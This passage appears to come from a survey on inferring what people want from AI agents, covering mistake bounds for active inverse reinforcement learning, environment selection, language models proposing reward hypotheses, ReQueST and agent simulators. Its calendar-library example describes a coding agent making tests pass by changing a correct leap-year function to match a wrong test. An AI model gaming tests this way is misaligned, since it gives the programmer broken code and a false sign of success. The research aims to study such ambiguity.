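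$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

which is $O(d^2\log(d/\epsilon))$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 1,600 mistakes for 10 unknown values and 19 million for 1,000.

Any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes. To prove this, Amin and colleagues have the adversary ask about one state at a time, always setting the task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. This is the same halving procedure as before, but each demonstration now reveals only one decision, so the factor of $d$ returns.

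The count includes only mistakes, so on routine tasks the person only has to glance at the result. However, an agent can stop making mistakes without learning the reward, for example by copying the first demonstration when every task is the same. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of the reward is guaranteed to be accurate only when no possible task could lead to another mistake.

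In the more realistic case, the person shows a single run instead of a whole policy. She starts from the point where the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never reach that situation. One run is a noisy sample of her policy, so the algorithm collects a batch of corrections before each update. The bound grows by a factor of order $1/\epsilon^2$, which is on the order of 10,000 when the accuracy $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

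### People who make mistakes

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) replaces the perfect demonstrator with an expert who follows the softmax model with a known reliability $c$. The learner works in one environment and chooses the state where the expert starts. It aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

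The proof turns on the information in each demonstration. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is some state where the learner's preferred action may be right or may be clearly wrong. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so watching her there yields at least a certain minimum of information. Initial uncertainty is finite, and dividing it by that minimum bounds the expected number of demonstrations. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound is

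$$\frac{4\,h\,A^2(A-1)^3 S}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-c(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}, \qquad h \le \ln 3\cdot S\,A\,(A-1)$$

For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, $c=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 1.5 trillion. On a grid of the same size with two possible starting squares, a variant of the method reached the same tolerances within 50 answers, each about a single square. The theorem is the first to show that learning ends even when the expert makes errors, but its bound is useless for planning a study. The bound also grows with roughly the seventh power of the number of actions, and that number is astronomical for an agent that can write any message.

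A bad rule for choosing queries can prevent learning altogether. Bajgar and colleagues tested an earlier rule that selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Their gridworld had a jail square with no way out, where all moves were equally good, so the expert moved at random. The rule kept selecting that square, and the learner gained nothing useful from the demonstrations. With each of two rules based on expected information, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

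### Choosing from a fixed set

In practice a designer has a limited collection of environments and cannot fully control what actions do. Amin and Singh keep the set of all rewards that fit the observations so far and measure the remaining ambiguity by its volume. A greedy algorithm picks the next environment to guarantee the largest cut in volume, whatever the person does there. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain total cut with $n$ environments, the greedy algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of that cut using at most $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume.

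That logarithm can be surprisingly large because, with many unknowns, removing most of the volume may barely narrow the range of each one. With 100 unknown rewards, narrowing each range by less than 5% removes 99% of the volume. Narrowing each to 1% of its original range leaves a fraction of $10^{-200}$, so guaranteeing that much precision makes the logarithm about 460. If the ideal strategy needed three mazes, the guaranteed upper bound for the greedy strategy would be at least about 1,400 mazes.

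Villin and colleagues track the uncertainty separately in each direction. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, so the learner has to find the weights $\theta$. The expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, which shrinks as a parameter $\eta$ grows. Let $V^*_P(\theta)$ be the most that she can achieve in environment $P$, including a bonus for randomness. They define the information that $P$ provides as the curvature of this function:

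$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$$

The slope of $V^*_P$ gives the amount of each feature that the expert expects to collect, so the curvature is how fast her behaviour changes as the weights change. If she chooses between an option worth 0 and an option worth $x$, and picks the second with probability $p$, the curvature with respect to $x$ is $\eta p(1-p)$. This is $0.25\eta$ if she is equally likely to pick either option and about $0.01\eta$ if she picks the second 99% of the time, so the close decision is about 25 times as informative about $x$. The halving procedures above work because they keep moving each choice towards indifference, where it is most informative.

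If the curvature in some direction is zero, changing the weights in that direction doesn't change her behaviour in $P$, so no number of demonstrations in $P$ can reveal the weights' component in that direction. The remaining directions form the identifiable subspace of $P$. Let $d_U$ be the number of independent directions that the available environments can together reveal.

To choose the next environment, the learner adds up the information from the $k$ rounds so far into $\mathcal{H}_k$, then looks for an environment that is informative where this total is small. Written as a ratio, the criterion is

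$$g_k(P) = \max_{v}\frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, v}$$

where $v$ ranges over the identifiable directions. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The environment with the highest score is thus the one where the learned reward could do worst, as well as the one with most left to reveal.

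One difficulty is that the curvature depends on the true weights, and a poor early estimate could lead the learner to the wrong environments. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up, in which it goes through all the environments in turn ("round-robin") until the estimate is reliable. After that it always chooses the highest score. If the warm-up takes no more than half of the $n$ rounds and the number of demonstrations per round, $m$, is not too large, the worst loss across the set falls as

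$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_\star$ is an "effective dimension", equal to $d_U/\eta$ when actions have certain outcomes and larger when chance plays a part. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the loss, and the number of environments does not appear in the formula. For round-robin selection, the same analysis gives $d_\star$ times the number of environments over $nm$. With 10,000 environments and 20 identifiable directions, that is 500 times as large.

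But the bound on the warm-up's length does depend on the number of environments. It is a whole number of passes through the full set, so a designer who relied on the guarantee with 10,000 environments would have to plan for at least 10,000 rounds before the active phase. The amount of information the warm-up has to collect also rises with about the fourth power of task length, so a task twice as long requires about 16 times as much.

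Environments outside the set add a second term to the loss, which more demonstrations within the set cannot reduce. For example, if every available maze has its lava walled off, demonstrations in those mazes give no information about how much the person dislikes lava, so the learned reward may fail in a maze where lava lies across the shortest path. Removing this error requires a different set of environments.

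### Selection in simulation

Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on sets of 10 randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The required warm-up can't be calculated because it depends on the unknown reward, so they used a third of the budget. They also ran a version without a warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, with standard errors below 0.35. In the first column, the training environments all differ to a similar degree. In the second, some are nearly redundant and others are isolated.

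| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (the 2024 regret method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME (imitation in several environments) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

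In the evenly diverse set, using several environments worked far better than using one, but the choice among them barely mattered, and the algorithm took them almost in turn. In the uneven set, active selection without a warm-up cut the loss by about a third compared with round-robin. It concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the single most isolated one. When all 10 environments revealed the same information, the methods performed about equally. These results support active selection where many environments are redundant. They are a weak test of the theorem, whose advantage over round-robin appears only when there are more environments than identifiable directions. The experiments almost certainly did not meet that condition, because they had only 10 environments and separate features for the states and actions.

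A second experiment used 100 random mazes of 49 squares, with three goals of unknown value. The version of the algorithm without a warm-up, which has no proof, needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may work from the start because it naturally tries unexplored directions first.

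The algorithm often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The simulated expert wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same. This helps the learner in any maze where the route to a goal crosses such squares. The 2024 regret method skips these mazes because regret measures only what the learner could lose in them, while the curvature criterion measures what they reveal about the reward in general. Unlike the rule that got stuck in the jail, the curvature criterion lowers a maze's score once the learner has seen what it reveals. But the finding depends on an expert who moves at random when all moves are equally good. A real person would probably stop, complain or look for a way round the wall, and the learner would need a different model to interpret that.

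The method also requires less computation than the regret method because it reuses the policies it computed while fitting the reward. It still needs an optimal policy for every environment used in that fitting.

### What carries over to language-model agents

A designer can satisfy the finite-set assumption by preparing scenarios in advance. The guarantee then extends to other situations that depend on the same directions of the reward.

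Known linear features are much harder to obtain. For an assistant that writes emails, someone would have to list everything the user cares about and find a way to score each item, so that her reward is a weighted sum of the scores. If she likes short messages to colleagues but finds them rude to clients, the list needs a feature for the combination of length and recipient. When a feature is missing, more demonstrations make the learner more certain about the weights for an incomplete list. Villin and colleagues propose learning the features with a neural network and applying their method to its last layer, but they have tested only small environments with finitely many states.

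Like the regret method, this method needs a solver, and without one nobody can compute the curvature of a scenario involving an inbox and a calendar. The expert also has to be close to optimal, with a known degree of randomness. If she is not, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to her shortfall, which more demonstrations do not remove. A person who spends an afternoon on a complicated task may fall far short of optimal.

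So none of the numerical guarantees applies directly to such agents, but the dependence on dimension seems likely to carry over. The difficulty of learning a reward depends much more on how many independent ways the reward can vary than on how many situations the agent might face. For example, when the reward is linear in a set of features, Amin and colleagues' bound on mistakes depends on the number of features, regardless of the number of states. If five known features captured everything a user wanted from an assistant, finding each weight to within 1% of its range would take at least 29 yes-or-no answers instead of thousands. The bound on mistakes at $\epsilon = 0.01$ would be about 400 instead of 19 million, and neither figure would depend on how many different inboxes the assistant handled.

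This also affects which scenarios are worth building. A learner given fifty scenarios that all test how the user weighs speed against cost learns about one tradeoff. If none of them involves someone else's private data, it will learn nothing about how she values privacy, and one scenario that does would be more useful than another fifty about speed and cost.

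## Language models as a source of reward hypotheses

The methods described so far start from a list of candidate rewards, or from features whose weights are the only unknowns. For an open-ended task, someone has to come up with that list, and a complete one is out of reach even in small worlds. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports that a game with five objects allows more than $10^{20}$ theories about its rules and objectives. Listing the candidates is harder still for requests in ordinary language, because people add requirements as they go along. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to "vanilla cake for 12", and adds "no dairy" only after the assistant asks a question.

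One way around this is to have a language model write the candidate rewards as sentences. The learner scores each sentence by its likelihood, the probability of what the person did if that sentence were true. It drops the sentences that fit badly and prompts the language model for revisions. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) does this by running Bayesian inference over a short list that a language model maintains. The arithmetic is the same as in the mazes, but the list is now a small sample from an unlimited space of possible rewards.

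### Inference over sentences

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on Zendo, a game in which the player works out a hidden rule about scenes of coloured blocks, such as that most of the blocks are red. The player sees one scene that follows the rule, then builds seven more to test her ideas, learning after each whether it follows the rule. She then classifies eight new scenes. The hidden rule corresponds to the reward, and the scenes she builds correspond to designed environments.

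Their method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which represents beliefs by a small pool of hypotheses called particles. Each particle is a sentence. After every experiment, the program does the following:

1. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the sentences that fit the results worst. The best ones stay as they are.
2. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, which predicts whether each scene so far follows the rule.
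3. The program weights each sentence by how well its predictions match the results and by how short it is. It also corrects for how likely the language model was to propose the sentence, so a sentence gains nothing from being an obvious thing to write.
4. The program draws a new pool in proportion to the weights. Strong sentences multiply and weak ones disappear.

For a sentence $h$, experiments $x_t$ and results $y_t$, the weights approximate

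$$P(h\mid x_{1:T},y_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(h)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t\mid x_t,h), \qquad P(h)\propto \frac{1}{\text{number of words in } h}$$

With "hard" rules, one contradictory result eliminates a sentence. With "fuzzy" rules, each sentence comes with an error rate and can survive some exceptions.

The hard version classified 6.55 of the eight scenes correctly on average, where guessing would get four. Human players got 5.26, and a language model playing the game directly got 4.60. An earlier approach, which uses all the results at once and then refines its guesses, got 6.18. The fuzzy version got 5.35, but it matched the pattern of human errors much better.

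The fuzzy score is more relevant to reward inference because people make mistakes, whereas Zendo's feedback is never wrong. A person who follows her goal 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of making 20 choices without a mistake, so a learner with hard rules would usually reject the right hypothesis.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) shows why the weights matter. In one task, a model had to learn from labelled examples that a sequence of four numbers belongs to class 1 if its sum is even. An earlier method, which revises a single sentence, was run five times on the same data. The best of the five runs always classified the test examples perfectly, but an equal vote among the five averaged 67% because wrong rules outvoted the right one. Weighting ten sentences by their likelihood gave 100%. The tasks were small and synthetic, they were tested with one language model,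 and the weighted method took about 15 times as long as a single run.

### Good at hypotheses, poor at experiments

In Zendo, the program also had to decide which scene to build next. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared three ways of choosing it. The table gives the average number of test scenes, out of eight, that the program classified correctly with each.

| Source of the next experiment | Hard rules | Fuzzy rules |
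|---|---|---|
| Language model asked for a good experiment | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Hand-written random generator | 5.84 | 5.03 |
| Largest expected information gain | 6.55 | 5.35 |

The language model had all the current hypotheses in its prompt, but its experiments were less useful than random ones. It did better when it only suggested ten candidate scenes and the program picked the one with the largest expected information gain. Ten random candidate scenes led to the same score of 6.55, so the improvement came from calculating how well each scene would distinguish between the hypotheses.

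In Zendo, a program can generate experiments at random because any pile of blocks is a valid experiment. Nobody can write a comparable generator for inboxes and code repositories, because a random assortment of emails and files would rarely test anything. Language models may therefore still be needed to suggest scenarios, even if something else has to choose among them.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. Selecting questions by information gain produced more informative questions than prompting a language model directly, even when the model reasoned before asking. The paper also supports using language models to propose hypotheses. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, a version of the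 method limited to five language-model proposals matched the pattern of human successes far better than a specialised search through up to 500,000 programs.

However, this work comes largely from the same research group, and the shopping test was a proof of concept with a fixed list of products and no random questions. The main language model was still GPT-4, from 2023, so the finding that language models choose poor experiments has held up in newer tests but has not been shown to hold for newer models.

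### OPEN: features in words, weights in numbers

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divide the work differently. Their system, OPEN, uses a language model to name the features that might matter, and Bayesian inference to find out how much each one matters to a particular person. They tested it on news recommendations:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. It also ranks them by importance.
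2. The system creates a set of imaginary readers, or "personas", each with its own weight for every feature. Weights vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. It considers questions that offer a choice between two articles with two features each. There are 45 such articles and so 990 different pairs. It selects the pair with the largest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question in ordinary English, with an invented example of each article.
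5. The system gives more weight to personas that would have made the same choice as the user, then draws new personas from the updated distribution.

The last step computes the likelihood with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax model from the mazes with two options and $c=1$. An article's value to a persona is the sum of the persona's weights for its features. A persona who values the first article 2 units more than the second would choose it 88% of the time, and a persona with the opposite tastes would choose it 12% of the time. If the user picks the first article, the odds shift toward the first persona by a factor of about 7.

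In each condition, 39 to 48 people answered questions for five minutes, then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues measured how quickly each method improved at predicting these choices. OPEN did better than a version in which GPT-4 wrote the paired questions without calculating their information gain. This agrees with the Zendo result, this time with answers from real people. OPEN also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. GPT-4 predicted choices far better from answers to its own open-ended questions than from answers to paired ones, but still not as well as OPEN.

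GPT-4's wording and the learned weights both mattered. When participants saw the feature lists without GPT-4's wording, they became much worse at expressing their preferences. Their own rankings of the ten features predicted their article choices poorly, and the learned weights did better.

OPEN makes the known features of the previous section much easier to obtain, but the set of features stays fixed during the conversation. A user who avoids upsetting stories at bedtime can answer questions about science and politics all evening without revealing this preference, unless GPT-4 has listed a similar feature. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave adding features mid-conversation to future work.

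### Principles from recorded choices

Reward hypotheses can also come from existing preference data. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model is given pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and writes principles that would explain the choices. A model then uses the principles to predict choices it has not seen. In tests on three datasets, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that these predictions were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that an improved version produces readable principles but still has difficulty with subtle preferences. Giving the principles to a language model as instructions did not clearly improve how well it followed requests.

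Clifford and colleagues found that different procedures can produce lists of principles that have quite different meanings but predict the recorded choices equally well. The data leave the same ambiguity here as between "get the coin" and "go right". Such lists are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but they cannot establish which one is right.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

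If a language model writes the true hypothesis with probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance that $n$ draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.01$, that chance is 37% for 100 draws and 5% for 300. With $p=0.001$, it takes about 3,000 draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

This formula holds only if draws are independent, and draws from one language model are not. Suppose the model would write the true hypothesis 2% of the time for half of all users and never for the other half. The average is still 1%, but 300 draws now miss it about 50% of the time, and further draws hardly help. Many draws will also be paraphrases of one another, so 300 draws may contain only a few dozen distinct rewards. Changing the prompt or the language model is likely to help more than drawing again.

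In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, better ranking made a large difference only when the right answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates. They used 30 multiple-choice questions with five answers each. In one version, the candidates were four rewordings of every answer. A method that compares candidates two at a time always picked the right answer, while asking a language model for the likeliest candidate worked about 60% of the time. In the other version, a language model wrote ten candidates from the question alone. The pairwise method then scored 33%, and every other method scored between 27% and 37%. The test is small, and quiz answers are only a stand-in for people's goals.

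The true hypothesis can also start on the list and later be dropped. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which people see examples from an unknown group of numbers. After 30, 31 and 33, people guess that the group is numbers around 30, and they keep that guess even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 arrives near the end instead, they guess multiples of three. The particle method shows the same effect. An exact Bayesian calculation would give the same answer in either order, but the better explanation may be dropped from a small pool of hypotheses before the evidence for it arrives.

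### When a wrong hypothesis wins

If the intended reward is not among the candidates, more evidence can make the learner confident in a false one. Bayesian updating compares the candidates only with each other, so one must end up with the highest probability even if all of them are wrong.

Imagine a manager who chooses between two drafts of a reply on 20 occasions. What she cares about is avoiding promises that a client could hold her to. A hypothesis to that effect would give each of her choices a probability of 0.9, but nobody has thought of it. The list contains "she prefers short replies", which gives each choice a probability of 0.6 because short drafts tend to promise less, and "she prefers formal replies", which gives each choice 0.4. The first fits every observation 1.5 times better than the second. After 20 choices, the odds in its favour are

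$$1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}325 \text{ to } 1$$

If both hypotheses started out equally likely, the learner is now 99.97% sure that she prefers short replies. An assistant trained on that conclusion might send a client a one-line reply agreeing to a deadline. The evidence would have favored the missing hypothesis over the short-reply hypothesis by the same 3,325 to 1, since 0.9 is also 1.5 times 0.6.

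Even when the true reward is on the list, a wrong model of the person can do similar damage, as with the short-sighted person in the gridworld. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) say in *Supervised Reward Inference* that preferring the simplest combination of a reward and a theory of how the person acts on it does not reliably find the right reward. They instead train a model on behaviour from tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer the reward directly. This worked well on simulated robot tasks, even with very poor demonstrations. However, the new behaviour has to resemble the training behaviour, and somebody has to supply the known rewards, which are missing for the tasks people give language-model agents.

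### Catch-alls, revisions and questions

One possible safeguard is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with some probability of its own. To be compared with the others, it must assign a probability to each observation. In the manager's case, the natural choice is 0.5 for each draft. But "short replies" assigned 0.6 to each of her 20 choices, so it beats the catch-all by $1.2^{20}$, or about 38 to 1, even if the two start out equal. The catch-all wins only when the best listed hypothesis predicts worse than a coin toss. For free text, there is no natural choice of probabilities. The designer would have to spread the catch-all's probability over every possible email, and the result would depend on how they did so. The catch-all also doesn't favor any action, so it cannot help to find a scenario that distinguishes between hypotheses. At most, a high probability on it can prompt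 the learner to stop and ask.

A more useful check is whether the leading hypothesis predicts as well as it should. If the manager preferred short replies and followed that preference nine times in ten, she would pick the shorter draft 12 or fewer times in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 choices. A learner that sees 12 can reject the hypothesis even if it has no better one. This works only if the learner sets its estimate of her reliability before seeing her choices. If it estimates reliability from the same choices, as fuzzy rules allow, it will conclude that she likes short replies but is careless 40% of the time, and it will keep the hypothesis.

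When predictions fail, the learner can show the failures to the language model and ask for new sentences. *Language and Experience* does something similar in games. Its agent normally performs one round of inference every 20 moves, but performs 20 rounds when it dies or meets a new kind of object. Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote borderline ones using examples where those principles had succeeded and failed. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65.5%.

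A language model can also revise too far, by writing an exception into the sentence, as in "she prefers short replies, except to the Leeds office". Whether the learner accepts this depends on how strongly it favours short sentences. Zhang and colleagues assume a 5% error rate, under which one wrong prediction divides a sentence's likelihood by 19. Lengthening the sentence from five words to ten divides its prior probability by 2 under the prior in the first Zendo experiments, and by about 148 under the prior that Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2026) used for number groups. At that error rate, a learner with the first prior would accept five extra words to explain a single exception, while one with the second would treat the exception as a mistake. The method does not determine which prior is right for a manager's emails.

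The person can add what the list lacks, as the shopper did with "no dairy". But people find it hard to notice omissions without examples to consider. In the OPEN study, participants who answered GPT-4's paired questions at first felt that the questions covered their preferences well. Their ratings dropped significantly after they chose between the real articles. This suggests showing someone a few concrete cases before asking "what have I missed?"

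All these safeguards work only if something goes visibly wrong. In the CoinRun training levels, the hypothesis "go right" would have passed every check. Another limit, noted by Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2026), is that their method cannot learn concepts the pretrained model does not already understand. An agent built on the same model may lack the same concepts, a problem that a later section discusses.

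### Is a sentence a reward?

A principle such as "be concise but thorough" must be interpreted before it can be used to score outcomes, and Clifford and colleagues measured how much the interpretations vary. When two language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. One model reading the same principle twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time.

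If each reading has the same, independent chance of being wrong, 81% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. An answer from someone who follows her goal nine times in ten would then favour the true hypothesis by about 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Averaging several readings reduces this noise but does not remove the differences between models. If one model scores the hypotheses and another acts on the winning sentence, the agent may pursue a different reward from the one the evidence supported.

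A list of written principles defines a reward even less completely, because it does not specify what to do when two principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues made predictions from the same principles in two ways, with a language model and with a majority vote in which each principle counts once. The two methods agreed 73% of the time. With the rewritten principles, agreement rose to 78%, and the majority vote became about as accurate as the language model.

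Two of the systems above partly solve this. OPEN represents the trade-offs as numerical weights, so the balance between science and politics does not depend on anyone's interpretation. A language model still has to judge which features each article has, but that is a narrower question than what the user wants. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2026) attach a Python program to each sentence in their games that determines which cases the hypothesis covers. For the shopping assistant they had to use a language model instead, because a program generally cannot test whether a shampoo suits a customer's answer.

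For most of what people want from an open-ended agent, the reward hypothesis is a sentence together with the model that interprets it. This pair can work as a reward if the model interprets the sentence consistently across the situations that matter. A designer can check this by having the model interpret the same sentence several times in each scenario. If the interpretations vary, the wording needs to be more specific before people spend time testing it.

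## Generating scenarios in which plausible intents lead to different actions

Suppose a language model has written two reward hypotheses as sentences, and both fit everything the person has done so far. To separate them, someone has to write a scenario, because no algorithm can search every possible inbox or code repository. Language models can write thousands of scenarios, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which to keep. The procedure would be:

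1. Take two live hypotheses.
2. Have a generator draft a scenario, with its instruction, files, tools and people.
3. Predict the best action under each hypothesis.
4. Keep the scenario if the two actions differ and the situation could plausibly arise.
5. Show it to the person, or use it in training.

### A wrong test

A programmer tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass". She may want the tests to report success, or she may want the code to be correct and regard passing tests as a sign of that. Fixing the bug usually achieves both, but the two goals lead to different actions when a test is wrong.

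Say the generator drafts a small calendar library. Its leap-year function correctly treats 2000 as a leap year and 1900 as a common year, but one test fails because it expects 1900 to be a leap year. The agent has at least three options. Under each hypothesis about what the programmer wants, an option scores 1 if it gives her that and 0 if it doesn't.

| Action | "The tests report success" | "The code is correct" |
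|---|---|---|
| Change the function so that 1900 is a leap year | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the function alone and report the wrong test | 0 | 1 |
| Correct the test | 1 | 1 |

The third option, correcting the test, reduces the regret to zero because an agent can choose it without knowing which hypothesis is true. The generator has to rule this option out, for example by putting the tests in a folder that the agent can read but not change. If the hypotheses are equally likely, either remaining action then loses 0.5 on average, as in the CoinRun level with the coin on the left. The hypotheses must therefore disagree about the best action, not just score some action differently.

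The word "correct" is also ambiguous. Microsoft Excel deliberately treats 1900 as a leap year, for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program. If the library converts Excel dates, the test may be right and the function wrong. A programmer who cares about correct code would then change the function, and the learner would count this as evidence that she only wants the tests to report success. Stating in the documentation that the library follows the Gregorian calendar would prevent this mistake.

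Without a solver, the third step has to use runs of an existing agent with each hypothesis in its prompt. Suppose these runs also predict how often the programmer would choose each action. If the agent changes the function in nine runs out of ten under one hypothesis and in one out of ten under the other, her choice gives about 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is correct. If it does so in seven and five runs out of ten, her choice gives only about 0.03 bits. A rule that keeps every scenario in which the rates differ would treat these two scenarios alike.

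### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a forerunner of this procedure for simple control tasks and a racing game. The paper explains the idea with the trolley problem, where a train is heading towards some people and a driver can divert it onto another track. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to harm bystanders agree if either track is empty, or if the current track has fewer people on it. They disagree if both tracks have people on them but the current track has more. Such cases are rare, so a learner that waits for them to occur may never see one.

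Their method, ReQueST, invents the cases. It first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, which gives the probability $p(\tau)$ of any trajectory $\tau$, meaning a starting state and the steps that follow. It then searches for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. $J$ scores how useful the labels would be, and the second term penalises implausible trajectories. A larger $\lambda$ gives more realistic queries.

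Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. The first selects trajectories on which several reward networks, trained on the same labels, disagree. This version is the closest to the fourth step above, with networks in place of sentences. The second selects trajectories with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can correct the network where it wrongly predicts a high reward. The third selects those with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states, and the last selects trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled.

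In a navigation task used to test ReQueST, the agent trained from the lower left corner of a map but started the test in the upper right, near a trap. The comparison methods used queries only about trajectories from the training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST generated queries about positions near the trap without sending the agent there. It learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. ReQueST also did better than the comparison methods in the racing game and at recognising handwritten digits that were missing from the training task.

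The conditions were favourable, though. Simulated users gave all the labels, using the true reward. The model that drew the digits had trained on all ten, including the five missing from the task, so it could produce the cases the learner needed to ask about. In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so a query could place the agent anywhere on the map. Asking about real trajectories worked as well as ReQueST or better on the digit and navigation tasks when the test conditions matched the training conditions.

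The racing game is a better guide to more complex settings because its states are images. There, the search produced trajectories that people could not understand, even with a large penalty, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real image and allow only steps that the learned model could predict. This setting, the most realistic one, worked best in the game, whereas an intermediate penalty worked best for digits. The queries with the lowest predicted reward were also the most useful in the game, because a car seldom leaves the road unless someone looks for cases where it does.

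The penalty needs changes to work for text. Every extra word lowers a document's log-probability, so a long email thread would score far worse than a short one even if both were ordinary. A designer would have to compare scenarios of similar length, or ask a person or a language model to judge how plausible each one is.

### Simulators for language-model agents

ReQueST needed a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For language-model agents, the prediction is usually text, such as a web page, the output of a command or a colleague's reply. Li, Wang and colleagues' (2026) survey of this work, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, distinguishes two ways to build a simulator. A language model can predict each response itself, or it can write a program that acts as the environment.

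The survey cites a study in which the first kind predicted single steps in structured text games with about 99% accuracy. At that accuracy, if errors are independent, about 82% of 20-step runs and 61% of 50-step runs would contain no mistakes. Realistic software is harder to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The simulator covers seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers.

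Another language model judged the simulator's fidelity by comparing its predicted responses with the real ones at 2,170 steps from real runs. It scored each prediction on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The best version of the simulator averaged 58.71 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. That version scored 68.49 on software engineering but only 37.82 on search, and factuality was the weakest of the five measures. The simulator is clearly not a faithful copy, although these are marks on a scale, so 58.71 does not mean that 59% of the responses were right.

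The simulator was still good enough to train agents that improved in real environments. One experiment used 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles tasks such as email and scheduling. Training in them raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. In another experiment, an agent trained by searching fictional worlds generated by the simulator. Its score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after training with a live search engine for a similar period.

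The simulator's most useful feature for building distinguishing scenarios is that a designer can control it in ordinary language. One of the team's examples asks for a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, where a software package downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. A designer could also ask for a read-only test that gets 1900 wrong. Using the simulator without such instructions lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a tool-use benchmark, from 32.4 to 31.5, while using it with them raised the score to 36.1. According to the team, the simulator had too little information to give faithful responses without the instructions.

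*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, despite the similar name. Its agents collected data from the web, wrote tools to read and change it, and tested the tools. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. A program calculates the result of each action, so there is no need to predict what a database would return. As the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978, the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500.

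A program can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests, so some of the tools they kept may fail nearly half of theirs. That may be tolerable in general training, but in a scenario meant to distinguish between intents, a faulty tool could change which action is best.

### What the generators select for

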